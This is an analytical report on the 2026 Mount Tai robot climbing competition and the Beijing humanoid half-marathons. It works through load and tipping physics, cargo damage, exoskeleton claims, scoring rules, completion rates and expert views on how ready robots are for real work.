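The rule about carrying the robot's own weight is hard to reconcile with the D50's continuous rating of 50 kilograms. The brochure doesn't give the D50's weight, but its wheeled relative, the D50WS, weighs 79 kilograms. If the D50 is nearly as heavy and carried its own weight throughout, it exceeded that rating for almost two hours. It more likely carried less for much of the route.

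A similar robot, AgiBot's D1 MaxPro, shows roughly how much energy it takes to carry a load. It weighs 68 kilograms, has a 2,081-watt-hour battery, and can walk about 21 kilometres without a load or 11 with 50 kilograms on its back (智元 2026). The load increases the total weight by 74 per cent, but the energy used per kilometre rises by about 90 per cent, from 99 to 189 watt-hours. These are the maker's figures, and different walking speeds in the two tests could explain part of the gap.

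Lingsi has disclosed more about its controller than most of the teams. The brochure describes two-stage reinforcement learning that combines vision, lidar and proprioception, with most of the training in simulation. This resembles the method used for ANYmal's hike, and the two stages may be teacher and student training, though the brochure doesn't explain them. According to the brochure, the legs should also take fewer knocks, which would help when carrying eggs.

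The D50WS came third. It was the only robot with wheels on its legs to win a medal in the quadruped events, according to 中山网, a news site in Lingsi's home city. Such a robot can roll along paving and step up stairs. If the average tread is 35 centimetres deep, the 2,100 steps cover about 700 metres, which leaves more than 2.5 kilometres where wheels could help, though they may have helped less on the cobbles.

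中山网 also reports that the D50 navigated fully autonomously. The article uses photographs from the company and quotes only a Lingsi representative, so it is weaker evidence than a referee's record would be.

### Why the first robot to finish didn't win

A GENISOM robot crossed the line first, despite restarting twice because its motors overheated. Li Jinxiang of GENISOM told Xinhua that it had started second and overtaken the robot that started first. But it placed outside the top three, and the medals went to the D50, the B2 and the D50WS.

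The staggered start is the simplest explanation, since the loaded robots also set off at two-minute intervals, according to Xinhua's English report. If the D50 started tenth, for example, it left 16 minutes after the GENISOM robot, so it could have finished 15 minutes after it and still had a time one minute faster.

That explanation fails if the D50 started first. The GENISOM robot would then have set off two minutes later and still finished earlier, so it must have been more than two minutes faster. It could only have lost through penalties, damaged goods or a smaller load. The race reports don't give the starting order or GENISOM's official time, so both explanations remain possible.

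Li said that finishing was itself a victory, and that data from a robot at its limits would be valuable for development. The restarts are not surprising, because the heat in a robot's motors rises faster than the load it carries.

The number of broken eggs is also unknown. CCTV News did not report how many marks a robot lost for a broken egg or watermelon, or how the organisers combined marks with times. Huxiu suggested that future races publish the share of cargo that arrives intact. Without that figure, the only support for the claim that a robot can deliver eggs up a mountain is that robots started with eggs and reached the top of the course.

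### How a load makes a robot tip

A load on a robot's back raises the centre of mass. The height of the combined centre is an average of the heights of the parts, weighted by their masses:

z = (m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + m₃z₃ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …)

Each m is the mass of one part, such as the robot, the boxes or the flasks, and each z is the height of that part's centre.

Chen's team had a frame and cloth pouches made for the race. Chen told CCTV News that putting flasks on top of the water and noodles would raise the centre of mass enough to drag the robot backwards down the stairs, so the team hung the flasks at the sides.

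The tipping formula for the A2's crouch shows how much this helps. Take a robot of 68 kilograms, like the D1 MaxPro, and assume that its centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and its front and hind feet are 80 centimetres apart. It carries 40 kilograms of boxes with their centre at 90 centimetres. Four flasks, weighing 10 kilograms in all, go either on top of the boxes at 120 centimetres or in side pouches at 60. With the flasks on top, the combined height is

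(68 × 50 + 40 × 90 + 10 × 120) ÷ 118 ≈ 69 centimetres,

and the robot tips when tan θ = 40 ÷ 69, at about 30 degrees. The table compares this with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Height of centre of mass | Tipping angle |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 50 cm | 39° |
| Flasks on top | 69 cm | 30° |
| Flasks in side pouches | 64 cm | 32° |
| Flasks in side pouches, boxes 10 cm further back | 64 cm | just under 30° |

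A stair with steps 20 centimetres high and 35 deep also slopes at just under 30 degrees. With the flasks on top, the robot could barely stand still there, and any jolt backwards would tip it over. The pouches add about two degrees of margin, a small gain that requires only some cloth.

A team also has to tie the load down, because if the boxes slide back by 10 centimetres, the robot loses everything it gained from the pouches, as the last row shows. An untied box starts to slide on a 30-degree slope if the coefficient of friction beneath it is below 0.58, and shaking makes sliding more likely. Zhou Tong of Yobotics told Xinhua that a loaded robot has to deal with possible shifts in its cargo at every step.

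The robot can compensate by leaning forward. If the robot with side pouches moves its centre of mass 10 centimetres towards its front feet, it doesn't tip until about 38 degrees. To lean like this on a steep stair, it has to bend its front legs and stretch its hind legs, which leaves less room to lift its front feet over the next edge.

Well before it tips, a loaded robot puts most of its weight on its hind legs. For a robot standing still with its centre of mass midway between the front and hind feet, the hind legs' share is

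share = ½ + z × tan θ ÷ (distance between front and hind feet)

On a 25-degree slope, this puts 79 per cent of the weight on the hind legs for the unloaded robot and 88 per cent for the one with side pouches. Because the total weight also rises from 68 to 118 kilograms, the force on the hind legs almost doubles. In the same posture, the hind-leg motors would give off nearly four times as much heat. The calculation ignores movement, but it suggests looking first at the hind legs for the cause of GENISOM's restarts.

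### Eggs and a smooth gait

In *Ponad 3000 schodów, jajka i arbuzy na plecach*, an article for a Polish technology magazine, Łysoń (2026) points out that sudden accelerations can damage a robot's cargo even when the robot keeps its balance.

Walking makes the body bounce. If it rises and falls smoothly by a distance A on either side of its average height, f times a second, the peak acceleration is

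a = A × (2πf)²

If the body bounces by 1 centimetre twice a second, its peak acceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, or about 16 per cent of gravity. At four bounces a second it is 64 per cent. If the bounce also grows to 2 centimetres, the peak acceleration exceeds gravity. At the top of each bounce, the body then drops faster than a loose egg can fall, so the egg lifts out of its tray and lands again a moment later.

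A robot that doubles its speed by taking steps twice as often subjects its cargo to four times the acceleration. Halving the step rate would double a team's time but cut the acceleration to a quarter. How far a team should slow down depends on the marks for each broken egg, which aren't public.

Hard landings are worse than regular bouncing. Suppose a foot misses an edge, the body drops freely for a short distance, and then it stops. The average force on the cargo during the stop is

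force = weight × (1 + drop ÷ stopping distance)

If the body drops 5 centimetres and stops within 1 centimetre, the force on the cargo is six times its weight. A layer of foam that compresses by another 4 centimetres reduces the force to twice the weight. Packing can therefore protect the eggs as much as a better walking controller can. The packing order also matters, because without the foam, a 5-kilogram watermelon on top of a tray would press on the eggs with the weight of 30 kilograms during the landing.

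Li told Xinhua that GENISOM had to work out how to carry the eggs steadily and break as few as possible. According to Łysoń, GENISOM's robot had a climbing mode that used no images of its surroundings. Instead, it used foot contact, joint load and body position to correct the length of its next step. ANYmal could also climb without images, but it found the first step by hitting it, which is a disadvantage when carrying eggs. It is unclear whether GENISOM used this mode in the load race, so the result can't be attributed to it.

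A team could also train the walking policy for fragile cargo by penalising bouncing and rocking more heavily than ANYmal's training did and by putting random loads on the simulated robots. These changes would favour a gentler gait.

### Robots and porters at work

Robot dogs were carrying goods on Mount Tai before the race. In December 2024, China Daily's *Robot dog trio takes on Mount Tai* described a large robot dog that carried a load while two smaller ones entertained tourists. The notice refers to the large one as if readers already knew of it, but presents all three mainly as an attraction.

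By 2026 the work had become more practical. A robot on the mountain trail carried water up and waste down, usually 30 to 45 kilograms at a time, according to Łysoń. It used cameras and lidar and could work for four to six hours on one battery. Wang Yunpeng, a deputy supervisor for the company that manages the area around Nantianmen, told Xinhua that robots had taken over part of the repetitive, heavy transport of supplies and rubbish. The reports don't give the share of the work done by robots, the number of robots, their cost or the weight they move in a year.

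At the D50's race pace, the climb to Hutiange takes nearly two hours. If the descent takes as long, a round trip lasts about three hours and 45 minutes, so by a rough estimate, one charge is enough for a single delivery of up to 45 kilograms and one load of rubbish on the way back. A robot would be faster without the race's stops, but crowds and rain, which Chen of Unitree mentioned as difficulties on this mountain, would slow it down.

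Supervision is likely to cost more than electricity, since even the D1 MaxPro's large battery holds only about two kilowatt-hours. If a robot takes two hours to carry 45 kilograms and one technician walks beside it, each kilogram requires 2.7 minutes of human work, the same as for a porter carrying that load at that speed. The technician's work is lighter, but the operator saves no labour and also has to pay for the robot. If one person can look after four robots, the figure falls to 40 seconds per kilogram. Technicians followed the robots closely at the race, so it provided little evidence that such savings are possible yet.

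Reliability has a similar effect on cost. Łysoń argues that a transport company would value a robot that completes the route hundreds of times without an engineer or expensive repairs over one that climbs it once in 44 minutes. The load race, however, tested each robot on a single day.

The coverage doesn't include the porters' opinions. 凤凰网山东 published a photograph of a porter on the way down meeting a loaded robot dog on the way up, captioned as a conversation across eras, but didn't quote the porter. Robots that carry water and rubbish could spare porters the most exhausting trips or take away their income, depending on who owns the robots and how the porters are paid.

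### How an exoskeleton times its push

An exoskeleton leaves balance and footholds to the wearer, but it has to push at the right moment.

Xinhua's report on the race describes a walking aid from MileBot, a company in Anhui province that began with medical devices. The aid weighs 1.8 kilograms, or about 2 with its battery. Dai Hui, a regional manager at the company, said the aid recognises different ways of walking, including the shorter steps of some older people, and adjusts its help. Several hospitals have used MileBot's exoskeletons to help patients recover the use of their legs.

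MileBot hasn't explained its timing method in these reports, but a common approach estimates how far the wearer has got through the current stride:

phase = time since the foot landed ÷ average duration of recent strides

Motion sensors detect when the foot lands and measure the angle of the thigh. On stairs, the hip starts bent and straightens as the leg lifts the body, so a device at the hip should push during that part of the stride and then let the leg swing freely.

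Suppose that recent strides took 1.4 seconds and the motor pushes for the first 40 per cent of each one, or 0.56 seconds. If the next stone is higher and the stride takes 1.7 seconds, the wearer needs help for 0.68 seconds, but the motor stops after 0.56, just before the leg has finished lifting. If the stone is lower than expected, the motor pushes for too long and gets in the way of the swing. A device can correct this by measuring the thigh angle and pushing until the hip is nearly straight. Mount Tai's uneven steps are a good test of this correction because an average of recent strides predicts the next one poorly.

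The motors in MileBot's device can also assist just one leg, which Dai said could help people partly paralysed by a stroke walk better. In another mode they resist the wearer's movement, so walking on level ground feels more like climbing.

### What a 2-kilogram device could save

Tourists on Mount Tai could borrow exoskeletons before the race. The state-owned tourism group and a Shenzhen company, 肯綮科技, had placed 500 at Hongmen, Zhongtianmen and Nantianmen, according to *登泰山不费腿，新款AI助力机器人10月投放* (葛, 2026). A new model, due in October, weighs less than 2 kilograms and folds into a backpack. It uses a camera and other sensors to recognise steps, steep slopes and gravel, and users can change its battery at Zhongtianmen.

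The new model is supposed to reduce the wearer's effort by 30 to 50 per cent. 葛 cites no test for this figure, and the journalists on the September press trip tried the older model.

A calculation shows how demanding the claim is. Lifting a 70-kilogram person by 20 centimetres takes 137 joules. To supply 30 per cent of that, the device must do 41 joules of work on each step. If the hip straightens by 50 degrees, or 0.87 radians, the motor needs an average torque of

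41 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 47 newton-metres.

That is about a quarter of the maximum torque of the A2's strongest joints, from a main unit that weighs 1 kilogram. To reach 50 per cent, the motor would need 79 newton-metres.

The battery also limits how much an exoskeleton can help. The 600-metre climb to Zhongtianmen takes about 114 watt-hours of lifting work, so supplying 30 per cent of it would take 34 watt-hours and supplying 50 per cent would take 57, before any losses in the motors. Good lithium-ion cells hold roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so a 200-gram battery, about the difference between MileBot's two published weights, would hold around 50. Supplying 30 per cent would use most of that charge, and supplying 50 per cent would require a larger battery or a second one.

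However, "effort" may not mean energy, and whether the claim is true may depend on the meaning used. A device could reduce the activity of one hip muscle by 30 per cent while reducing the whole body's energy use by much less, and a climb can feel easier without using less energy.

A controlled trial would settle the question by having the same people climb the same stairs at the same speed with the device switched on, with it switched off and without it, in random order. A mask would measure their oxygen use. In an invented example, a person uses 30 units of oxygen without the device, 31 with it switched off and 28 with it switched on. Switching on the motors cuts oxygen use by nearly 10 per cent, but the wearer uses only 7 per cent less than without the device. Tourists need the 7 per cent figure, though a maker might prefer to advertise the larger one.

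### The exoskeleton event

凤凰网山东 photographed some of the exoskeleton wearers arriving at Zhongtianmen. None of the race reports explains how the organisers measured the reduction in effort or whether anyone climbed without a device for comparison.

Finishing times would be a poor substitute because they would mostly reflect how fit each company's wearer was. An ordinary visitor can take three times as long as a keen climber, a difference that would easily hide a saving of 10 or even 30 per cent.

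The winner's name is also missing from the main results, since Xinhua and 人民網日本語版 name winners only for the other three official events.

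## The Beijing half-marathons as a comparison

The Mount Tai competition has taken place once, but Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoids twice, on 19 April 2025 and 19 April 2026. Both races covered 21.0975 kilometres in E-Town, a development zone on the south-eastern edge of the city. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing institute X-Humanoid, won the first in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. Lightning (called Flash in some English reports), from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the second in 50 minutes 26 seconds. It beat the human world record of 57:20 by nearly seven minutes and ran more than three times as fast as the previous year's winner.

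### How many robots finished in 2025

Accounts of the first race differ on how many robots took part and how many finished. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of 21 robots finished within the allotted four hours, while Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that six of 20 teams finished. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) gives six of 21.

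The official number of teams was 20, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Teams could bring spare robots, which may be why some reporters counted 21. The difference between four and six finishers probably comes from the time limit. In March the organisers had announced a limit of about three and a half hours, but on race day CCTV News gave it as 4 hours 10 minutes. Two robots may have finished after Bloomberg's four-hour mark but within the limit. Six out of 20 is therefore the better figure for completed runs, though nobody seems to have published a full list of times.

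A team could also finish without any of its robots covering the whole distance. The clock kept running during battery changes, and each replacement robot added a penalty of at least ten minutes. One team from the Beijing company Noetix used three replacements and received more than an hour of penalties, according to Bloomberg. Three ten-minute penalties would have totaled half an hour, so the penalty must have risen with each replacement. Tiangong Ultra needed three battery changes but no replacement.

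People did most of the steering. Tiangong Ultra followed a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his back, and it fell once. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the other robots, and some held them on leashes. A Unitree G1 fell at the start, and Unitree told TechNode that another team had been operating it. An independent team also entered the G1 that later overheated on Mount Tai.

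### The 2026 scoring

For the second race, the organisers put autonomous and remote-controlled robots into one ranking. Sun (2025), in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, gives the formulas, which were still provisional four months before the race:

autonomous robot: result = net time + penalties

remote-controlled robot: result = 1.2 × net time + penalties

The organisers kept the weight of 1.2 for remote-controlled robots, and it changed who won. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). Multiplied by 1.2, its time became 57:59, behind Lightning's 50:26 and the two autonomous Honor robots that took about 51 and 53 minutes. A remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

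Any weight above about 1.05 would have put Lightning ahead, so the exact value hardly affected who came first. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the quadrupeds on Mount Tai, because the organisers there haven't published their weights.

About 40 per cent of the robots in Beijing ran autonomously. Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told Xinhua that the weight was meant to encourage the development of autonomous navigation. People could intervene with an autonomous robot in only four kinds of situation, according to Li (2026) in a report for the news site Huanqiu. Operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in their vehicles unless they had a pressing reason to leave.

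The organisers also offered to help each team map the course (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). "Autonomous" therefore probably meant following a map and avoiding obstacles, as it did for Cyvet on Mount Tai, rather than exploring an unknown route.

The robots started 30 seconds apart, and a judge in a golf cart accompanied each one, recording violations, battery changes and penalties as they happened. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the timing system also used radio chips and pressure-sensitive mats at the start, the finish, the checkpoints and the aid stations. Each judge saw a robot's entire run, which no referee could do on Mount Tai because golf carts can't climb the stairs. Teams again changed batteries during the race. The organisers' summaries don't give the 2026 penalty for a replacement robot, so it is unclear whether that rule became stricter.

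### What improved in a year

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | more than 100 |
| Teams that finished | 6 | 47 |
| Time limit | 4 h 10 min | 3 h 40 min |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Tiangong Ultra's best reported time | 2:40:42 | about 1:15 |
| How the winner found its way | followed a person | autonomous navigation |

The figure of 47 finishers comes from a Reuters report that CCTV News summarised. TUM gave the number of entrants as 124, which would mean that 38 per cent finished, compared with 30 per cent the year before. If some entrants never started, the share of starters who finished was higher, but still below 47 per cent. The winning speed more than tripled, while the typical team was only somewhat more likely to finish.

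Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because six finishers out of 20 are compatible with an underlying completion rate of about 12 to 54 per cent. But the 2026 robots had half an hour less to finish, and many of the teams were new to the event, so the experienced teams may have made real progress despite the similar rates.

The winning time has a different problem, because the fastest of 100 robots will usually be faster than the fastest of 20. If each team has a 2 per cent chance of building a robot that can finish in under an hour, a field of 20 has about a 33 per cent chance of including one and a field of 100 has an 87 per cent chance, even though the average team is no better. The prizes also grew, from 5,000 yuan for first place to industrial orders worth more than a million, which gave companies a better reason to build a robot specially for the race.

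Tiangong Ultra is a fairer test because it ran in both years, so a larger field can't explain its improvement. Its time fell from 2:40:42 to about 1:15:00 (Zhou, 2026, *Letter from China*), which means it ran slightly more than twice as fast. Zhao Wen, an engineer on the project, credited better running control, communication and perception. Xinhua's photographs show a robot labeled "Tiangong Ultra-2025" in the 2026 race. If this was the old hardware with new software, its time would show how much of the gain came from software, but the race reports don't give that time.

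The course also changed. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) calls the 2026 route harder because it had more curves and slopes. The number of turns rose from 14 to 22, but TechNode reported slopes of nine degrees in 2025, a gradient of about 16 per cent, and Zhou gives a maximum of 8 per cent for 2026. Unless TechNode confused degrees with per cent, the steepest part of the course became gentler. This change is too small to explain a threefold gain in speed, but it makes the comparison less exact.

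Robots made similar gains over shorter distances at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Global Times puts the best time of 2025 at over 12 seconds, but the Beijing News gives 21.50 for the same class and names the winning robot, so 21.50 is probably correct. The winning time for 1,500 metres dropped from 6:34.40 to 2:21.64. Robots still fell on the flat indoor track. Jimu News described falls in four of the eight opening heats of the 400 metres for large robots. One robot gave off sparks and another tore the track. A third got up and finished, then hit some equipment and broke apart.

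### Roads and stairs

Zhou Tong of Yobotics told Xinhua that running races test robots on fairly standard tracks under controllable conditions, whereas Mount Tai is real outdoor terrain. The Beijing course had manhole covers and alternating hard and soft surfaces, but a robot can put its foot almost anywhere on a road.

A robot running at 7 metres per second and taking three and a half steps a second would cover 2 metres with each step. If a foot landed 10 centimetres short, the robot would lose 5 per cent of that step, and the foot would still land on asphalt. A 20-centimetre foot in the middle of a stone step 30 centimetres deep has 5 centimetres to spare at each end. If it lands 10 centimetres short, a quarter of the sole hangs over the edge, and if it lands 10 centimetres too far forward, the toe hits the next step.

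Maps are also less useful on stairs. At the August games, the robots located themselves to within centimetres on a three-dimensional map their teams had made beforehand, according to the Beijing News. That is easily accurate enough to keep a robot in its lane, but on narrow steps an error of a few centimetres can leave no spare room for the foot.

The amount of climbing differs even more. The 2026 half-marathon had 100 metres of ascent in total. The humanoids on Mount Tai climbed slightly more than that in 1.6 kilometres, assuming that their 600 or so steps were of average height:

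| | Beijing 2026, humanoids | Mount Tai, humanoids | Mount Tai, quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 21.1 km | 1.6 km | 3.9 km |
| Ascent | 100 m | about 120 m | 600 m |
| Ascent per kilometre | about 5 m | about 75 m | about 150 m |
| Winner's speed | 7.0 m/s | 0.97 m/s | 1.49 m/s |
| Winner's height gain per second | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.23 m |

NE01, the winning humanoid on Mount Tai, moved forward at a seventh of Lightning's speed but gained height about twice as fast. Neither result shows which robot is better. Lightning, which raced on a road, might have stumbled on the first uneven step or beaten NE01 easily.

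Versions of the E1 from Yobotics competed in both the April half-marathon and the Mount Tai race, where the E1 came second. The one in Beijing finished within 3 hours 40 minutes, so it averaged at least 1.6 metres per second, including any stops. On Mount Tai, the E1 averaged 0.73 metres per second over a course less than a tenth as long. The stairs therefore cut its speed by more than half, even on the easiest part of the mountain, though the two versions may have differed and a person steered the one in Beijing.

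Road speed is also a poor guide to performance on stairs. A policy trained on a simulated road doesn't learn to find the edge of a step, so a team can make a humanoid much faster on asphalt without improving its choice of footholds. Beijing's organisers ran a separate rescue challenge with 17 obstacles on the day before the 2026 half-marathon, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). Results from that event would probably be better evidence of how robots handle rough ground than any half-marathon time.

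Cooling is the improvement most likely to carry over to Mount Tai. Honor's engineers gave Lightning liquid cooling, and the robot ran for 50 minutes, nearly twice as long as NE01 needed to reach Doumugong. This is good evidence that a humanoid can work hard for that long without overheating. Many teams could not yet do this. An engineer from a Shanghai company told Xinmin Evening News (2026) that higher speeds had sharply raised the temperature of their robot's joints, and that overheated motors could make it fall. But motors on stairs have to produce high torque at low speed, which makes them especially prone to overheating, so Lightning's cooling might still be inadequate on a mountain.

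### Why Mount Tai has no trend yet

The two Beijing races are fairly strong evidence that, within a year, the best humanoids became much faster on roads and stopped needing a person to lead them. The Mount Tai race can't show similar progress because there is no earlier race to compare it with, and the wet qualifying round a week before is not a substitute.

Beijing's rate of improvement is also a poor guide to Mount Tai, because two races are too few to project even a third in Beijing. Another proportional gain of the same size would cut the winning time to about 16 minutes, a speed of 80 kilometres an hour. The next half-marathon will show whether the gains are slowing down. It is due on 18 April 2027, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026).

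A second race on Mount Tai would measure progress only if the organisers kept the routes the same and published the numbers of starters, finishers and interventions. The humanoid course is the most likely to change, because the organisers cut about two thirds of its steps shortly before the first race. If they restore the longer course, a better robot than NE01 could easily take more than 27 minutes. But they timed NE01 separately to Doumugong and from there to Hutiange, so a later robot could be compared with it on either stretch.

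## The trade fair and the claim that robots are leaving the laboratory

At the July launch, CMG presented the race as a move "from the laboratory into the arena" and linked it to a government programme. CCTV News quoted a joint notice from the industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies. The notice calls for training humanoids and other embodied AI in real settings, collecting good data from physical robots and putting the machines into regular use. CMG called the race a vivid example of this programme.

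Liu Wenqiang, a vice president of the China Centre for Information Industry Development, made a similar case at the opening ceremony. Xinhua reported that Liu called real settings a natural test platform for robots and hoped teams would turn their technical breakthroughs into safe, reliable and affordable products. Liu's claim is more modest than CMG's because Liu spoke of the products as still to come.

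The robots did leave the laboratory on 2 November, but people steered, cooled and repaired many of them on the way up, so it is far from clear that they could manage without the laboratory's engineers.

A newer contest has used the same slogan. Xinhua's *Out of the lab! 100+ teams test robots in 13 real-world tasks* (2026) describes more than 100 teams in Ma'anshan, Anhui province, testing humanoids and other embodied AI in five settings with cluttered spaces, awkward lighting and limited height. A mix of tasks should reveal more about practical work than a climb does, but this short notice from 6 December gives no results.

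### Why race at all?

Xiang Ligang, president of the Beijing Institute of Intelligent Era Industry, argued in Global Times that robots improve faster through competition than through laboratory trials alone. Competing in the same conditions soon exposes the robots' weaknesses, and teams can copy what works for their rivals. Xiang also compared robot contests to early exhibitions of aircraft and cars, which attracted public attention and investment.

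The Mount Tai race supports the point about weaknesses. Zhang Guoteng of Shandong University, whose team had seen the foot screws snap, told CCTV News that a laboratory can build similar steps but can hardly reproduce such a long, continuous course. For research, Zhang valued the measurements and engineering experience more than the result. Xing Li of GENISOM told Xinhua that the company had learned from the course what to adjust for mass production.

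Copying rivals is harder because each team keeps its own data on motor temperatures and joint forces, although anyone on the stairway could see that a robot was crouching or had a camera on its chest. Unless the teams share that data, the industry as a whole learns much less from a race than they do.

A race is also a weak test of reliability, because each robot gets only one official run. A robot that fails on one climb in ten will usually finish and look just as dependable as one that never fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails on fewer than one climb in 20, a team would need 59 successful climbs in a row, since

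0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

### The completion rate

On 10 November the city of Tai'an put the overall completion rate at 86.5 per cent for 89 teams, according to CCTV News. Race-day reports had not included this figure. It matches 77 finishers, so about 12 teams probably failed to finish. In Beijing's April half-marathon, only about 38 per cent of entrants finished.

The figure combines very different events, though. It presumably includes the exoskeletons, whose wearers did most of the climbing, and the humanoids on their shortened course. If, for example, 25 teams entered the humanoid race and ten of the 12 failures happened there, only 60 per cent of the humanoid teams would have finished, compared with 97 per cent of the others. If the failures were spread evenly, the humanoids' rate would be about 86 per cent, and the city's overall figure would be the same.

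The report on the announcement also leaves out what counted as finishing. A robot may have counted even if someone pulled it up a steep section, and a team may have counted even if only one of its four robots reached the end.

Even taken at face value, a success rate of 86.5 per cent would be good for a first race but poor for a delivery service. At that rate, a robot making one trip a day would fail about once a week.

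### What specialists said afterwards

Zhang Weimin, the Beijing professor who had criticised the robots' footing on irregular ground, thought their ability to correct their own mistakes mattered more. Zhang told Science and Technology Daily that a working robot has to notice when it slips, misses a step, meets an obstacle or has a hot joint, and then slow down, change its gait or find another route without being told. At Mount Tai, a person could often do this for the robot, with a time penalty at most.

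Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the same newspaper that the main bottleneck for humanoids is sustained autonomous work, not the "brain". Wang thinks robots can already understand their surroundings, follow instructions and learn complex movements, but that their decisions, movement control and hardware don't yet work together properly. Finishing a limited task is also much easier than dealing with unexpected problems alone, day after day.

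Li Jinxiang of GENISOM emphasized the robot's brain more, telling Xinhua that robots need to rely on their own sensing, algorithms and large AI models to move. The hot motors and broken screws on the mountain support Wang Peng's view, while the robots that needed steering support Li's. Counting failures by cause would show which problem stopped more robots.

Huxiu reported that Wang Xiao, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, thought the results of a successful climb could carry over to inspections of power facilities, tunnels and chemical plants, but only after the robots had operated for a long time and been shown to be worth their cost.

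China Daily's *Robots' mountain climbing shows industry advances* (2026) prints excerpts from interviews with Wang Xiao and Zhang Guoteng without marking who is speaking. In one passage, which fits Wang Xiao's views, the speaker accepts that the robots' mobility meets basic requirements but warns that they aren't necessarily ready for real tasks.

To check whether a robot is worth its cost, a buyer can estimate how long it takes to pay for itself:

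payback time = price ÷ (yearly value of its work − upkeep − supervision)

In an invented example, a robot costs 200,000 yuan. Each year it does work worth 100,000 yuan and needs 20,000 yuan of upkeep and 60,000 yuan of supervision. It pays for itself in ten years, by which time it may have worn out. Halving the cost of supervision cuts this to four years.

The people who defended the race mostly accepted these limits. Li told Xinhua that having technicians follow the robots was a stage the industry had to go through. Zhang Guoteng said the final aim was for a robot to reach its destination quickly, stably and autonomously and do its task there, rather than simply to be fast. Xiang called the race a milestone and a reality check.

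Some news coverage went further. Global Times wrote that the competition had shown robots moving into practical uses such as rescue, inspection and delivery. The load race imitated delivery, but no official event involved inspection or rescue.

### Which jobs are near

The specialists differ less about the order of jobs than about what holds robots back:

| Who | Now or soon | Later |
|---|---|---|
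| Zhang Guoteng | Quadrupeds in industrial inspection, logistics and military use; humanoids in education, research and entertainment, with trials in car plants and industrial logistics | Mountain patrols, disaster rescue, scouting at fires |
| Wang Peng | Fixed factory stations, warehouse handling, patrols of closed sites | Homes, where children or pets may suddenly get in the way |
| Wang Xiao | Dangerous places first, then heavy and repetitive work | Fast work that needs high precision |
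| Unnamed expert at Liu's institute | Some specific jobs within two or three years | Housework and high-risk rescue without human help |

Closed sites are among the first places to use robots because the tasks there have clear limits and the operator can easily arrange charging, repairs and a human takeover. It is harder to say when robots will be used for rescue. Xinhua reported that UNIUBI hopes its Mount Tai data will help robots in emergencies. Wang Peng thought a mixture of human teamwork, remote control and partial autonomy was more realistic for now, and that quadrupeds or tracked robots were better suited than humanoids to some of the terrain.

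Dangerous workplaces have requirements that a mountain race doesn't test. The China Daily excerpts call for a dust-resistant body that can't set off an explosion, and for reliable accuracy and force. The robot should also handle abnormal conditions by itself. If it reaches the limits of safe operation, it should shut down, ask for help or let a person take over remotely.

Factory work is the clearest point of dispute. The same excerpts advise caution about precision assembly and flexible materials, which leave little room for error. But 鲁网's *机器人从技术验证走向进厂“真干活”* (2026) describes robots from the company 它石智航 doing this kind of work in a car-assembly workshop, where they pick up soft cables, lay them in place and plug them in.

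The article reads like company publicity and gives no error rate or comparison with human workers. It also describes the company's larger projects as still in large-scale verification. In March the company set a Guinness World Record for the most fine wiring assembled in an hour, but a one-hour record, like a mountain race, shows little about how the robots perform over months.

### What the organisers could publish

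Huxiu proposed a standard record for the next race that would list each robot's actual climbing time, human interventions, battery changes, repairs, cargo damage, network conditions and causes of failure. The unnamed expert told Science and Technology Daily that robots should be judged by how long they work, how many tasks they complete, how often people intervene and whether they recover from accidents by themselves.

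The fastest robot may not be the most useful. In an invented example, robot A climbs in 42 minutes and needs help three times, while robot B takes 70 minutes and needs no help. If each intervention adds 50 seconds, A's result is 44 minutes 30 seconds and it wins easily. But A needs help every 14 minutes on average, so a technician has to stay close by, whereas B could work unattended.

Repairs can be measured in a similar way:

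availability = working time ÷ (working time + time lost to repairs)

If a robot walks for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes for new foot parts, its availability is 83 per cent. A race time that leaves out the repair would make the robot look better than it is.

Causes of failure matter because a broken screw, an overheated motor and a lost position on the map need different solutions. Teams have little reason to publish these details, especially if their rivals don't, so the organisers would probably have to make publication a condition of entry. The city's announcement five days after Huxiu's proposal included the overall completion rate but, judging by the CCTV News report, none of the proposed measures.

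### The fair and its 28 projects

Tai'an held a trade fair and investment meetings alongside the race. The fair had 110 exhibitors and about 20,000 visits, and companies signed 28 projects in areas such as manufacturing, data, training and computing, according to CCTV News. Zhang Bin, an official in the city's commerce bureau, hoped that future fairs would bring more embodied-AI companies to Tai'an.

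Some exhibitors were looking for customers. One wanted to work with local companies because Tai'an has many industrial sites. Another showed a firefighting water cannon that could go into a fire in place of the lead firefighter. These machines have a clearer purpose than a racing robot, but the fair didn't test them either.

The city put the total investment in the 28 projects at 3.95 billion yuan, an average of about 141 million yuan each. Signing a project does not mean that work has begun, but the CCTV News report said the 28 projects had "landed", which suggests they were already under way. The November announcement gave the total value but not the number of projects that had started. Huxiu wanted the organisers to report on the projects' progress at the next event, and called for follow-up on how many signings led to working robots and repeat orders.

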